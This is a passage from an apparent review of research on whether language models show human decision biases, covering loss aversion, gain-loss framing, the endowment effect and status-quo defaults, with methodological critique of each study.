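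The stimuli differ just as much. Ross and colleagues told the models the expected value of each lottery, while Wang and colleagues told them not to calculate it. Jia and colleagues told the models that they were starting with $10, which may make the losses seem to come out of someone else's money. Some studies used famous lotteries that may have appeared in the models' training data along with the human answers, and Ross and colleagues said they could not rule this out. The order of the options also matters. Tak and colleagues shuffled the options within each question. Wang and colleagues shuffled the order of the lotteries, but the template they printed lists the riskier option first.

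Models also differ from one another, most clearly within a single study, where the questions and method stay the same. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus behaved very differently on one list in 2024, even allowing for the width of the intervals. A trend across generations is harder to establish. Both the method and the lotteries changed between the results for GPT-4 Turbo (1.48) and GPT-4o (about 1). The newer GPT-5-Mini reached the upper limit of 4.000, but it was told not to calculate expected values, while Qwen3 could reason freely and came out near 1. That instruction could explain much of the contrast, though neither paper tests the same model with and without it.

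The estimates in these studies run from 0.01 to 6.32, but many of the extreme values lie at search limits, have wide intervals or come from models that prospect theory did not fit. The better-supported results for default prompts, such as those for GPT-4o and for Qwen3 with reasoning on, are near 1. They are well below the traditional human figure of 2.25 but close to 1.07, the lowest of the recent human estimates.

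## The same outcomes described as gains or as losses

The lottery experiments varied the amounts at stake to find the point at which a model stopped betting. A framing experiment keeps the outcomes the same and changes only how they are described. If the model then chooses differently, the change is called a framing effect.

### The $1,000 and $2,000 problem

Two problems in Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper isolate the effect. In the first, you receive $1,000 on top of whatever you own and choose between a sure gain of $500 and a coin toss to gain $1,000 or nothing. In the second, you receive $2,000 on top of whatever you own and choose between a sure loss of $500 and a coin toss to lose $1,000 or nothing.

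| You receive | You end up with, if you take the sure option | You end up with, if you toss the coin |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $1,500 | $1,000 or $2,000 |
| $2,000 | $1,500 | $1,000 or $2,000 |

The final amounts are the same in both problems, so anyone who cares only about how much money they end up with should answer both the same way, unless they are indifferent between the options. Most people took the sure gain in the first problem and the coin toss in the second.

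Prospect theory explains the switch by assuming that people treat the gift as their new reference point, so the same amounts look like gains in one problem and losses in the other. The curvature of the value function then produces the switch. With both exponents at 0.88, the sure gain of $500 is better than the coin toss, with a value of about 237 against 218. In the loss version, the toss is better whatever λ is. At λ = 2.25, the sure loss has a value of about −534 and the toss about −491, and at λ = 1 the values are −237 and −218.

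The pair therefore tests whether choices depend on a reference point, but it can't measure λ. Someone with a λ of 2.25 whose value function is linear for gains and linear for losses would be indifferent in both problems. The switch doesn't prove that the value function is curved either, because a person who weights a 50% chance at less than one half would also switch.

### Older and newer models, smaller and larger

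Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave this pair of problems to twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They tested a large model, a smaller version and a predecessor from each company. Most of the models date from 2023 and 2024, and none is a reasoning model. The researchers put both problems in one prompt, told the model to treat them as separate, and ran the prompt 100 times per model. They counted the usual human switch as human-like and choosing the sure option in both problems as rational.

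They also asked whether the model would accept a coin toss to win $110 or lose $100, which most people refuse. Another pair of problems offered a choice between a sure $5 and a 1-in-1,000 chance of $5,000, first as gains and then as losses. People tend to gamble for the gain but accept the sure $5 loss, because they give small probabilities too much weight. The table shows how often the four large models gave the human-like answer.

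| Question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 and $2,000 problem | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Win $110 or lose $100 | 0% | 66% | 88% | 0% |
| 1-in-1,000 chance of $5,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4 switched options between the two halves of the paired problem in every run, but it also accepted the $110 bet every time. If value is linear in money, accepting that bet implies a λ below 1.1. This suggests that a complete framing effect can occur without visible loss aversion. Llama 3 70B took the sure option in both halves of the paired problem and also accepted the bet.

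The unanimous answers should be interpreted with some caution, because this famous problem may have been in the training data along with people's usual answer. But the long-shot problem comes from the same 1979 paper, and none of the four models gave the human answer to it.

Across all six questions about preferences, which also covered topics such as delayed rewards and unknown odds, the large newer models were 23 percentage points less likely than their predecessors to answer rationally and 27 points more likely to answer like people. But on ten questions about beliefs, such as whether a coin that has just landed heads is more likely to land tails next, the newer models were 41 points more likely to answer rationally. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may pass on human preferences, while more data and computing power help models get statistical questions right,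 but they did not test either explanation.

The evidence on model size is weaker. Larger models gave rational answers to the preference questions less often than smaller ones, by 33 points, but the 22-point rise in human-like answers was not statistically significant. The OpenAI comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because GPT-4o, used as the smaller version of GPT-4, is also newer. Six questions are also too few to establish a general rule about preferences, especially when the models disagree as much as they do on the $110 bet.

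Across all twelve models, telling the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility raised the share of rational answers by only about 4 points on the preference questions and 3 on the belief questions. Adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility did not help further. Adding a summary of the 1979 paper, with an instruction to avoid the mistakes it describes, lowered the share of rational answers on the three prospect-theory questions by about 29 points compared with the investor prompt alone. The researchers attribute this drop to information overload. The models may also have imitated the behaviour in the summary, much as GPT-4o did when Yechiam and Tarabeih gave it an abstract about loss aversion.

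### Saved or lost

More recent conversational models also show large framing effects. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave the models a scenario in which a disease threatens 600 people. In the gain version, the safe option saves 200 for certain, and the risky one has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. The loss version describes the same safe option as 400 certain deaths. The researchers also wrote gain and loss versions of three other scenarios, about a reserve fund, storm damage and a wildfire.

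All six models answered without a thinking step, and all chose the safe option less often when the outcomes were described as losses rather than gains. The drop was 27 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 41 for GPT-4o, 60 for GPT-4o-mini, 62 for GPT-4.1, 69 for Qwen3 235B and 79 for Llama 4 Maverick. Each scenario appeared with both wordings, so differences between topics cannot explain these gaps.

In other runs, the models could first read up to four short cards about the options, on topics such as cost, timing and the worst case. GPT-4.1's gap shrank to 4 points with four cards, while GPT-4o-mini's grew to 66. But most of the cards counted against the gamble, so a model that read them had a new reason to choose the safe option under either wording. That could shrink the gap even if the model were just as sensitive to the frame.

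The researchers also tested 198 students. Among decisions made after reading no cards or only one, the safe choice was 19 points less common in the loss scenarios than in the gain scenarios. This gap is smaller than for any of the six models tested without cards, but the comparison is rough because the students saw different topics as gains and as losses, and always saw the gains first.

### Reasoning and conversational models

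*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 American participants on the same three pairs of lotteries. One pair offered an 80% chance of winning 5,000 or a sure gain of 3,500. Its loss version offered an 80% chance of losing 5,000 or a sure loss of 3,500. Each model answered every version ten times.

The models fell into two groups. The choices of the reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, closely followed expected value, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation was below 0.5. Neither group closely resembled the human participants, whose choices had a correlation of only 0.14 with expected value. Among the leading commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the participants best, with a correlation of 0.42.

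Ge and colleagues report that reasoning models barely respond to framing, while conversational models respond to it more than people do. Their measure, frame consistency, compares how often a chooser picks the same option, such as the gamble, in the two versions:

frame consistency = 1 − average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

Here p is the share of choices that go to that option. A perfect score means that the choices in the loss version mirror those in the gain version. A chooser who follows expected value gets a perfect score, because reversing the signs also reverses which option is better. The expected gain is 4,000 from the gamble and 3,500 from the sure option, so this chooser takes the gamble for gains and the sure option for losses. Choosers who don't follow expected value can also get a perfect score.

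| Chooser | Takes the gamble for gains | Takes the gamble for losses | Frame consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows expected value | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Follows the classic human pattern | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Always takes the sure option | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Picks at random | 50% | 50% | 1 |

The measure therefore counts the usual human reversal as consistent. It also favours a divided population. If half the participants choose each option in both versions, the group gets a perfect score even if many of its members switched options. These two properties make it hard to interpret the finding that people are less sensitive to framing than conversational models.

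The order of the options also makes the scores harder to interpret. A model that always picks the first option ignores the frame, yet it scores zero if each order is scored separately, as the formula implies. Conversational models were strongly affected by order, so some of their apparent sensitivity to framing may come from picking by position. The claim about reasoning models is better supported, since their choices also correlate closely with expected value.

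These lotteries cannot give a reliable λ either, because none of them mixes gains with losses. When Ge and colleagues fitted standard prospect theory anyway, their estimate of λ for GPT-5.1 was 1,000, the upper limit of the search, although the model's choices closely followed expected value. Their estimate for GPT-4.1 was 0.01, the lower limit.

Ge and colleagues compared related open models to find out what separates the two groups. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like a conversational model, and its mathematical counterpart behaved like a reasoning model. The instruction-following and thinking versions of Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B split the same way. The researchers conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is a key difference.

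The Olmo comparison complicates this conclusion. Olmo's developers released copies from several stages of training, and the conversational and thinking versions already differed after the stage in which a model learns from example answers. Later stages had no systematic effect. But the conversational version started from an early copy of the thinking version, so it had already received some of the same reasoning training. Further training on conversational answers may have undone the effect of that reasoning training, or the model may need to work through the problem before it answers. The Qwen3 models that Tak and colleagues tested with reasoning switched on made near-neutral choices, which fits either explanation.

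When Ge and colleagues replaced a lottery's stated probabilities with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs, the conversational models' choices moved sharply away from expected value and became more like people's. The leading reasoning models' choices changed less. Asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most conversational models closer to expected value, but asking for a mathematical explanation often helped less.

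### Do the two studies conflict?

Bini and colleagues found that preferences became more human-like as models advanced, while Ge and colleagues found that some of the newest models follow expected value. The studies have no models in common. Bini and colleagues tested only conversational models, so the fair comparison is with the conversational group in Ge and colleagues' later study, whose choices also departed from expected value. Ge and colleagues also found that larger open models were generally both more human-like and closer to expected value.

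The problems differ as well. In each choice in the later study, one option has a higher expected value than the other. In the $1,000 and $2,000 problem, the sure option and the coin toss have the same expected value, so GPT-5.1 could follow expected value perfectly and still switch between the two halves of that problem. The later lotteries also came without a starting gift, so the gain and loss versions led to different final amounts. They test whether preferences reverse when gains become losses, which is not quite the same as testing whether preferences change when one outcome is described in two ways.

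The two methods can score the same behaviour differently. A model that takes the sure option in both halves of the paired problem is rational by Bini and colleagues' method, but would have a frame consistency of zero. The results are therefore compatible, and seem to conflict mostly because they come from different kinds of model tested on different problems. They don't show what a reasoning model does when expected value favours neither option.

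### Framing in realistic scenarios

*An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) tested choices of this kind on two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking switched on, as well as on Claude Sonnet 4 without thinking, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Every scenario offered a choice between a sure 0.5 points, a 50% chance of 1 point and a 25% chance of 2 points, each worth 0.5 points on average. The points stood for things like territory, market share or a lead in a game.

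Payne scored the three options 0, 1 and 2 from least to most risky, then subtracted the average score in the gain version from the average in the loss version. A positive number means more risk-taking under loss wording, and the largest possible effect is 2. The table gives the range across the five models.

| Scenario | Lowest and highest effect |
|---|---|
| Championship game | +1.40 to +1.84 |
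| Border dispute | +0.24 to +0.64 |
| Maritime crisis | +0.23 to +0.44 |
| Border dispute, in French | −0.16 to +0.45 |
| Trade route | −0.36 to +0.08 |
| Business merger | −0.24 to +0.12 |
| Career change | −0.60 to −0.37 |

Payne writes in the abstract that military scenarios produced far larger framing effects than civilian ones. The border and maritime disputes did produce far larger effects than the merger, but the championship game, a civilian scenario, had by far the largest effect. The career scenario had a sizeable effect in the opposite direction. Averaged over scenarios and models, the effect was about +0.38 for civilian scenarios and +0.22 for geopolitical ones. In the discussion, Payne groups the championship game with the military scenarios, which fits the results better.

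The championship result is also weak evidence of framing, because the two versions describe different games. In the gain version, the score is tied with two minutes left, so a sure half-point lead is very valuable. In the loss version, the team trails by 15 points, so preventing the opponent from gaining another half point is almost useless. A coach who cared only about winning could sensibly play safe in the first game and attack in the second, and GPT-4o gave roughly this reason for attacking. The border scenario has the same problem to a lesser degree, since defending occupied land and using a crisis to gain territory are different aims.

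Reasoning did not prevent the framing effect in these scenarios. The effect for o3 was +1.64 in the championship game and +0.27 in the border dispute, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored about the same with and without thinking. Payne reports that o3 calculated expected values in about 85% of its answers to the military scenarios. The options had equal expected values, so the calculation gave o3 no reason to prefer one, and its choice depended on the story.

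When Payne replaced the stories with mathematical notation, GPT-4o and o3 almost always reported indifference, and when they had to choose, they took the certain option in both the gain and loss frames. Payne concludes that the bias comes from the language of the scenarios. However, the comparison may not isolate the effect of language, because in the sample answers o3 uses a linear value function, under which indifference is the correct answer.

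*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that reasoning models can respond to wording. Its 240 scenarios cover decisions in health, finance, careers and law. They state the odds of the proposed action either as a chance of success, such as 60%, or as the matching chance of failure, 40%. Each model answered yes, no or uncertain when asked whether to take the action.

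The seven models changed their recommendation with the wording in 32.4% of cases. The rate was 33.4% for GPT-5, 32.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 22.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini. Nearly all the changes were to or from "uncertain", and models switched directly between yes and no in only 0.6% of cases. In a smaller test on three of the models, answers differed far more between the two wordings than between repeated runs of the same wording.

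Loss wording mostly made the advice more cautious, whereas in the disease problem it encouraged gambling. This is probably because the loss wording applies to a different option. In the disease problem, "400 people will die for certain" makes the safe choice look bad, while "a 40% chance of failure" draws attention to what could go wrong with the risky one.

Both this study and the one by Ge and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. Framing barely affected its responses in the lotteries but changed its advice in about a third of the scenarios. A lottery's expected value can be calculated, but no calculation settles whether a 60% chance of success justifies a medical treatment. When Zhang and colleagues converted the probabilities to a standard form, the share of changed recommendations fell from 34.2% to 6.7% in a test with repeated runs.

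## Buying and selling prices

Lotteries and framing problems test how a model treats gains and losses, mostly of money. The endowment effect concerns things a person owns, so testing it requires comparing an owner with a non-owner. Few researchers have done this with language models, and their results differ even in the direction of the effect.

### Pricing and exchange

The pricing design, which the Cornell mug markets used, compares owners' selling prices (WTA) with non-owners' buying prices (WTP). In the exchange design, the experimenter gives each participant one of two items, such as a mug or a chocolate bar, and offers to swap it for the other. Nobody has to name a price. The size of the effect is

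P(ends with the mug, given the mug) − P(ends with the mug, given the chocolate)

If 70% of the mug owners keep their mugs and 30% of the chocolate owners swap their chocolate for a mug, the effect is 40 percentage points. If ownership makes no difference, the effect is zero.

The exchange design is harder to use with a language model than with people. People's tastes differ, so some people in any group will be close to indifferent between the two items, and ownership can change their choice. With one model, the preferences are the same in all hundred sessions. If the model clearly prefers mugs, it will keep the mug when given one and swap the chocolate when given that, and the formula will give zero even if ownership adds some value. The design therefore needs two items that the model values almost equally. Pricing avoids this problem, but a model can answer with a price from its training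 data.

González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025), in *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, built an exchange test for role-playing models. They gave the model a profile of a small-scale society, such as the Hadza of Tanzania, and told it to respond as a typical member. They then showed it pictures of two items, because researchers who tested real Hadza people had laid the items on the ground in front of them. The paper presents the test mainly as a way to try out experiments before fieldwork. The test measures how a model predicts a Hadza person would trade, which may differ from how the model would treat something of its own.

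### What ownership means in a prompt

In one experiment, Tak and colleagues used a single sentence in the prompt to make the model an owner: "You have just been given this brand new item." In the buyer's version, they told the model that it did not own the item.

People can show an endowment effect for things they own only hypothetically. *Eliciting the Endowment Effect under Assigned Ownership* (2018) describes a questionnaire that assigned people either the legroom on a flight or the right to recline a seat into it. Selling prices (WTA) were 15 to 20 times buying prices (WTP), compared with about twice for mugs. Passengers argue about this right, so the ratio may reflect the dispute as much as the ownership. Still, the result suggests that if a model shows no endowment effect for a mug, the fact that the mug is imaginary is not enough to explain why.

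A researcher could make a model's ownership more substantial by keeping the item in an inventory throughout a long task, giving the model a later need for it, and deducting each purchase from a budget. The prompts that Tak and colleagues used had none of these features, and the exchange ended once the model named a price.

### The rare coins

In *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*, Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023) reported early evidence of an endowment effect in ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, a model OpenAI has long since replaced. ChatGPT tended not to answer questions about money, so the researchers wrote a story without prices.

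In the story, a coin collector found an extremely rare coin two years ago and has just found the only other one ever minted. The two are indistinguishable. The local museum asks for one of the coins, and the collector agrees. The researchers asked ChatGPT to take the collector's perspective and say which coin it would donate. They ran 40 separate sessions, varying the order of the coins in the question. They also asked 40 American online workers the same question.

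ChatGPT kept the older coin in 37 of its 40 sessions, and 34 of the 40 people did the same. When asked to justify its choice, ChatGPT most often cited the older coin's sentimental value. Most of the people also mentioned something like attachment or nostalgia.

The collector owns both coins, so the experiment compares long ownership with short ownership and has no condition without ownership. It also can't measure how much the older coin is worth to the owner. Because the coins are identical, neither choice has a downside, so the slightest reason is enough to decide. Someone who would pay a dollar to keep the older coin would give the same answer as someone who would pay a thousand.

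ChatGPT's justifications are also weak evidence of why it chose as it did. In three sessions it gave away the older coin on the grounds that the coin was historically significant and belonged in a museum, while in three others it gave the same significance as a reason to keep the coin.

### Twenty models on a percentage scale

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models from 2024 on 30 biases, using business scenarios in which the model usually played a manager. To test for the endowment effect, they asked the model in one prompt for the least it would accept to give up an asset it owned, and in another for the most it would pay for the same asset if it did not own it. The model could reason freely before choosing a percentage from 0% to 100% in steps of ten.

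The score for each pair of answers is

score = (WTA − WTP) / the larger of the two

A model that answers 60% as a seller and 40% as a buyer scores 0.33. A person whose selling price is twice their buying price, as in the mug experiments, scores 0.5. The score is more sensitive to small differences when the answers are low. Answers of 20% and 10% score 0.5, while answers of 100% and 90% score 0.1.

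Each model answered 1,000 pairs, and its result is the average score.

| Model | Average endowment score |
|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 0.16 |
| WizardLM-2 8x22B | 0.14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.29 |

Six of the 20 models scored above zero, twelve scored below it, and two rounded to zero at two decimal places. The overall average was −0.05, and a program that picked answers at random scored −0.01. No model came close to the 0.5 typical of people in the mug experiments. Models from the same developer could score on opposite sides of zero, as GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did.

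The percentage scale may hide part of an effect. If a model treats 100% as the full market value, its selling price can't exceed that value, even though an attached owner might want more. This ceiling can't explain the negative scores, though, because it limits buyers as well as sellers.

If loss aversion causes the endowment effect in models, more loss-averse models should show a larger endowment effect. Malberg and colleagues also gave each model a loss-aversion score, and across the 20 models this score has a slightly negative correlation with the endowment effect, about −0.2. For example, Qwen2.5 72B had one of the highest loss-aversion scores (0.69) but a reversed endowment effect. Gemini 1.5 Pro had one of the largest endowment effects, with almost no loss aversion (0.01).

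This is only weak evidence against a link, because the loss-aversion test has problems of its own. The model chose between a sure gain and a gamble with equal chances of losing that amount or winning more than twice as much. Malberg and colleagues describe the gamble as better on average, but it is only if the prize is more than three times the sure gain. For smaller prizes, a model that maximised expected value would take the sure gain and look loss averse.

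### Proposals and decisions of one's own

Two other tests by Malberg and colleagues concern work instead of goods. In one, the model rated a proposal from either a colleague on its own team or an outsider. In the other, it read evidence that a past decision had been wrong and reported how much it would change the decision. The prompt attributed the decision either to the model or to someone else.

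Most models slightly favoured what was theirs. Scores ranged from 0.01 to 0.16 for proposals, where random answers scored 0.02, and from 0.00 to 0.17 for decisions, where random answers scored 0.01. On the seven-point scale for proposals, lowering a rating from 6 to 5 gives a score of 0.17, so even the highest average for proposals equals about one point.

These small preferences may not come from ownership. A colleague on the same team may know the company's needs better than an outsider, which is a fair reason to rate the colleague's proposal higher. The result of the decision test is harder to explain this way, although a model might assume it had good reasons for its earlier decision. Neither test involved prices, so they don't show what price a model would demand for its own work.

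### The reversed effect

Tak and colleagues (2026) used ordinary goods, including a ceramic mug, a spiral notebook, a ballpoint pen, a USB drive and a travel umbrella. Each prompt gave a short neutral description of a new item. The seller's version asked for the minimum price the model would accept, and the buyer's version asked for the maximum it would pay. The model answered with a single dollar amount. The researchers averaged the prices over all items and wordings and calculated the gap:

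ΔE = mean WTA − mean WTP

With neutral prompts, ΔE was below zero in every model tested, including Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3-7B. The models' selling prices for items they owned were lower than their buying prices for items they did not. With reasoning on, Qwen3-4B's average selling price was $5.17 and its average buying price was $7.89, a gap of −$2.72. Converted to the measure that Malberg and colleagues used, this gap is about −0.34, lower than the average score of any model in their study.

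If owners ask more than buyers offer, some worthwhile trades do not happen, but nobody loses money. Qwen3-4B's gap runs the other way, so a model that acted on its prices could buy a mug for $7.89 and sell it back for $5.17, losing $2.72 each time. Anyone who noticed this could repeat the trade until the model ran out of money.

Tak and colleagues suspected that the model interpreted "sell" as a sign that the item was unwanted, so they wrote two more versions of the seller's prompt. In the "unload" version, the seller had bought the item but wanted to get rid of it. In the "gift" version, the item was an unexpected present that somebody else wanted to buy. They also repeated the experiment after inducing sadness or disgust, either with a prompt or by changing the model's internal activations. The table shows the average prices for Qwen3-4B in dollars.

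| Condition | Sell | Buy | ΔE | Sell, "unload" version | Sell, "gift" version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5.17 | 7.89 | −2.72 | 3.84 | 4.13 |
| Sadness, by prompt | 4.45 | 7.44 | −2.99 | 3.75 | 4.59 |
| Disgust, by prompt | 3.18 | 4.82 | −1.64 | 2.53 | 3.97 |
| Sadness, by activations | 5.21 | 9.95 | −4.74 | 5.23 | 3.97 |
| Disgust, by activations | 4.12 | 10.14 | −6.02 | 3.28 | 3.48 |

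The endowment effect stayed reversed in all five rows, and both alternative selling prices were also below the buying price. Tak and colleagues report that the gift version raised prices relative to the unload version. This holds in four of the five rows, but when they induced sadness through activations, the gift price was $1.26 lower than the unload price.

The neutral row gives a stronger reason to doubt their suspicion that the original wording made the model eager to get rid of the item. If it had, the gift version should have raised the price above $5.17. Instead, it lowered the price to $4.13, even though the prompt mentioned a willing buyer.

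Inducing emotions changed the prices but did not restore the human pattern. In an earlier human experiment, sadness lowered selling prices and raised buying prices, while disgust lowered both. Only the disgust prompt moved both of Qwen3-4B's prices in the directions seen in humans. Inducing disgust through the model's activations lowered the selling price but raised the buying price, as sadness did in the human experiment.

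These averages cover only a handful of cheap goods, and the one or two most expensive could account for much of a gap in dollars. The models are also small compared with the leading commercial ones. But the reversal appeared in three families of models, and many of the models that Malberg and colleagues tested tended in the same direction, so it is unlikely to be specific to Qwen3.

### Why would a model sell for less than it would pay?

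One possible explanation is that the models recall market prices. People usually write about buying new goods from shops and selling their own things second-hand, often at a discount. A model that learned both kinds of price could easily give $8 for a mug as a buyer and $5 as a seller, whereas a model that learned only one price would give it in both roles, and ΔE would be zero. The two extra versions of the seller's prompt, an unwanted purchase and an unwanted gift, fit this explanation because both describe typical second-hand goods and both lowered the neutral price.

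Tak and colleagues suggest a different cause. Post-training, which teaches models to be helpful after their initial training on text, may also teach them to name a fair price instead of pursuing their own advantage. Fairness alone doesn't predict a reversal, however, because a fair price should be the same for buyer and seller. The model would have to be generous to the other party in both roles, asking too little as a seller and offering too much as a buyer.

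The models may also have nothing at stake. Qwen3-4B can't drink from the mug, so any price is a gain, and it has no budget, so it loses nothing by offering a high price. That would push the selling price down and the buying price up. In an unrelated example that Tak and colleagues print, the same model's reasoning includes the possibility of being indifferent between $20 and $30 because an AI can't receive money, though it eventually chooses the $30. One example can't show that such reasoning affects its prices, but it makes the explanation plausible.

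A simpler possibility is that the models respond to the words "minimum" and "maximum", which appear in capitals in the prompts. If a model's estimate of a mug's value ranges from $5 to $8, it might give the bottom of that range when asked for a minimum and the top when asked for a maximum. This would reverse the endowment effect even if ownership had no influence. The unload and gift versions can't rule this out, because the models were still asked for a minimum in both.

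These explanations are all consistent with the rare-coin result. The coin story includes a collector, a lucky find and two years of possession, whereas the mug in the later experiment had no history. In human writing, stories like the coin one often lead to sentimental value. Suri and colleagues wrote a new scenario so that ChatGPT could not repeat a published answer, but a new scenario can still follow a familiar plot. ChatGPT may have continued the story as a person would, without valuing owned things more in general.

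### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts a different response to some change in the experiment.

| Explanation | Change to the experiment | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of shop and second-hand prices | Use invented goods that have no market price | The gap shrinks or disappears |
| Generosity learned in post-training | Test copies of a model from before and after post-training | The reversal appears only afterwards |
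| Nothing at stake | Give the model a budget and a later use for the item | The selling price rises and the buying price falls |
| Literal reading of "minimum" and "maximum" | Offer fixed prices and ask for yes or no | The gap shrinks or disappears |
| Copying a familiar story (coins only) | Replace the story with two inventory entries and their dates | The preference for the older coin disappears |

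Researchers could make the post-training comparison using copies of Olmo from different stages of training. A copy from before post-training may not answer in the required format, so they would first need to show it a few examples that do not suggest a gap between buying and selling prices in either direction.

The most informative single experiment would probably repeat the one at Simon Fraser University, with sellers, buyers and choosers each responding to a list of fixed prices so that none has to state a minimum or maximum. Sellers and choosers face the same material choice, so any difference between them would come from ownership or from associations with the word "sell". Researchers could reduce the effect of those associations by asking sellers to choose between keeping a mug and receiving cash, and choosers to choose between receiving a mug and receiving cash.

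Running this with both everyday and invented goods would also test whether models are recalling prices. If sellers and choosers gave the same answers while buyers still offered more, the difference would have to come from how models treat spending. If sellers asked for less than choosers even for invented goods, recall of second-hand prices could not easily explain the gap.

Researchers can also avoid stated prices altogether. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, had models act as travel assistants and choose between options, then estimated how much each feature and each extra dollar affected the choice. In a simple model of this kind, the implied willingness to pay for a view is

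WTP = −(effect of a view) / (effect of one extra dollar in price)

If a view adds 0.6 to an option's score and each dollar subtracts 0.02, the view is worth $30. A researcher could adapt this method to the endowment effect by telling the model in half of the prompts that it already has the room with the view, then estimating the view's value separately for each half. The model never states a price, so it has less opportunity to repeat one from its training data.

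Asking for both prices in the same conversation, as well as in separate ones, would also help, since *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports that models rated monetary outcomes differently when they could compare them. With both questions in context, a model might detect that its buying price is higher than its selling price. If the gap disappeared only in shared conversations, the model could still lose money in a market where it bought and sold in separate sessions.

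## Defaults and the current state of affairs

Owners who keep their mugs are also staying with the current state of affairs, as are customers who never cancel a contract. Researchers can test language models for this tendency without using prices, by marking one option as current or preselected. Their results conflict, partly because there can be several reasons why a model chooses the marked option.

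### Four reasons to stay put

Suppose a company buys its software from supplier A, and a model must decide whether to stay or switch to supplier B. The renewal form already has A ticked, and the contract renews automatically. If the model stays with A, it may prefer the current state, accept whatever is preselected, prefer inaction, or treat the tick as a recommendation, so an experiment needs a separate control for each explanation.

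| Possible reason | Control that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Preferring the current state | Make B the current supplier in half of the prompts, leave the form blank and require an active choice either way |
| Accepting a preselected option | Use a new customer who has no supplier, tick A, B or neither at random, and require a confirming click for every choice |
| Preferring inaction | In half of the prompts, let the contract lapse unless the company renews it, so that keeping A takes action |
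| Following an apparent recommendation | Tell the model in half of the prompts that a coin toss decided which box to tick |

If telling the model that the tick is random removes the tick's effect, the model had been treating it as advice. None of the experiments below includes all four controls, so their results may have more than one explanation.

### Exchanging the labels

Malberg and colleagues included a status-quo test in their study of 20 models from 2024. Each prompt described a business decision with two options and presented one as the status quo. A second prompt presented the other option as the status quo. The model answered both prompts on a seven-point scale. A general preference for one option cancels out because the model would favour that option in both prompts.

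On a scale from 1 (strong preference for option A) to 7 (strong preference for option B), a model that answers 3 when A is current and 5 when B is current scores (5 − 3)/5 = 0.4 by the same formula as in the endowment test. A model that answers 5 both times scores zero, even though it prefers B. A negative score means the model leans towards whichever option is not current.

The models' average score was strongly negative, so they tended to prefer change. GPT-4o scored −0.43, which is what a model would get by answering 7 when A is the current option and 4 when B is. This preference for change is unusual in the study, where most of the 30 biases ran in the same direction as in people.

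The only other strong reversal was in the disposition effect, the tendency of investors to sell assets that have risen and keep those that have fallen. Economists often attribute it to a reluctance to make a loss final. The models had to sell one of two assets they owned, one that had gained 10% to 50% and one that had lost a similar percentage. They tended to sell the one that had fallen. Investment advice often recommends selling losing assets, so the models may have followed that advice without weighing losses any less than gains.

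Advice in the training data could also explain the preference for change. Business writing tends to praise new strategies, and a manager who is considering an alternative usually has some reason to be dissatisfied, so mentioning an alternative may act as a recommendation. Swapping the labels doesn't remove this hint, because the hint moves to whichever option is new. Researchers could weaken it by stating in the prompt that the company reviews the decision every year, whether or not anything is wrong.

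### The prize table

*LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) tested defaults, a kind of nudge, with a game that other researchers had designed for people. A nudge is a change in how options are presented that steers choices without forbidding any option or changing the incentives much. The game shows a table with a row for each kind of prize and a column for each basket, and each cell hides how many of that prize the basket holds. Players can see how many points each kind of prize is worth, and they can uncover cells for 2 points each before choosing a basket. They receive the basket's value minus the points they spent.

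For example, suppose prize A is worth 5 points and prize B is worth 25. A basket with eight of A and two of B is worth 8 × 5 + 2 × 25 = 90 points. A basket with three of A and four of B is worth 3 × 5 + 4 × 25 = 115.

In half of the games, the program offered one basket as the default before the player had uncovered anything. The player could accept it or decline and play as usual. The default was always the basket with the most prizes (the 90-point basket in the example). That basket is the best choice when all prizes have the same value, and a fairly good guess otherwise.

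People chose the default basket 51% of the time when the game did not mark it and 88% of the time when it did. When the basket was marked, GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku chose it 100% of the time, GPT-3.5 Turbo 99% and Gemini 1.5 Flash 94%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose it between 89% and 91% of the time, close to the human rate.

People accepted the default 88% of the time, so a model's rate could be at most 12 percentage points higher. A model at 100% might be slightly more inclined than people to accept a default, or it might accept any default, however bad. Both would produce the same result. Converting the percentages to odds doesn't help, because 88% is about 7 to 1 and 100% is infinite. The GPT-3.5 Turbo result is somewhat better evidence of exaggeration, since the model's rate started at only 33% and rose by 66 points, compared with 37 points for people. A fairer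 test would use defaults that people accept about half the time.

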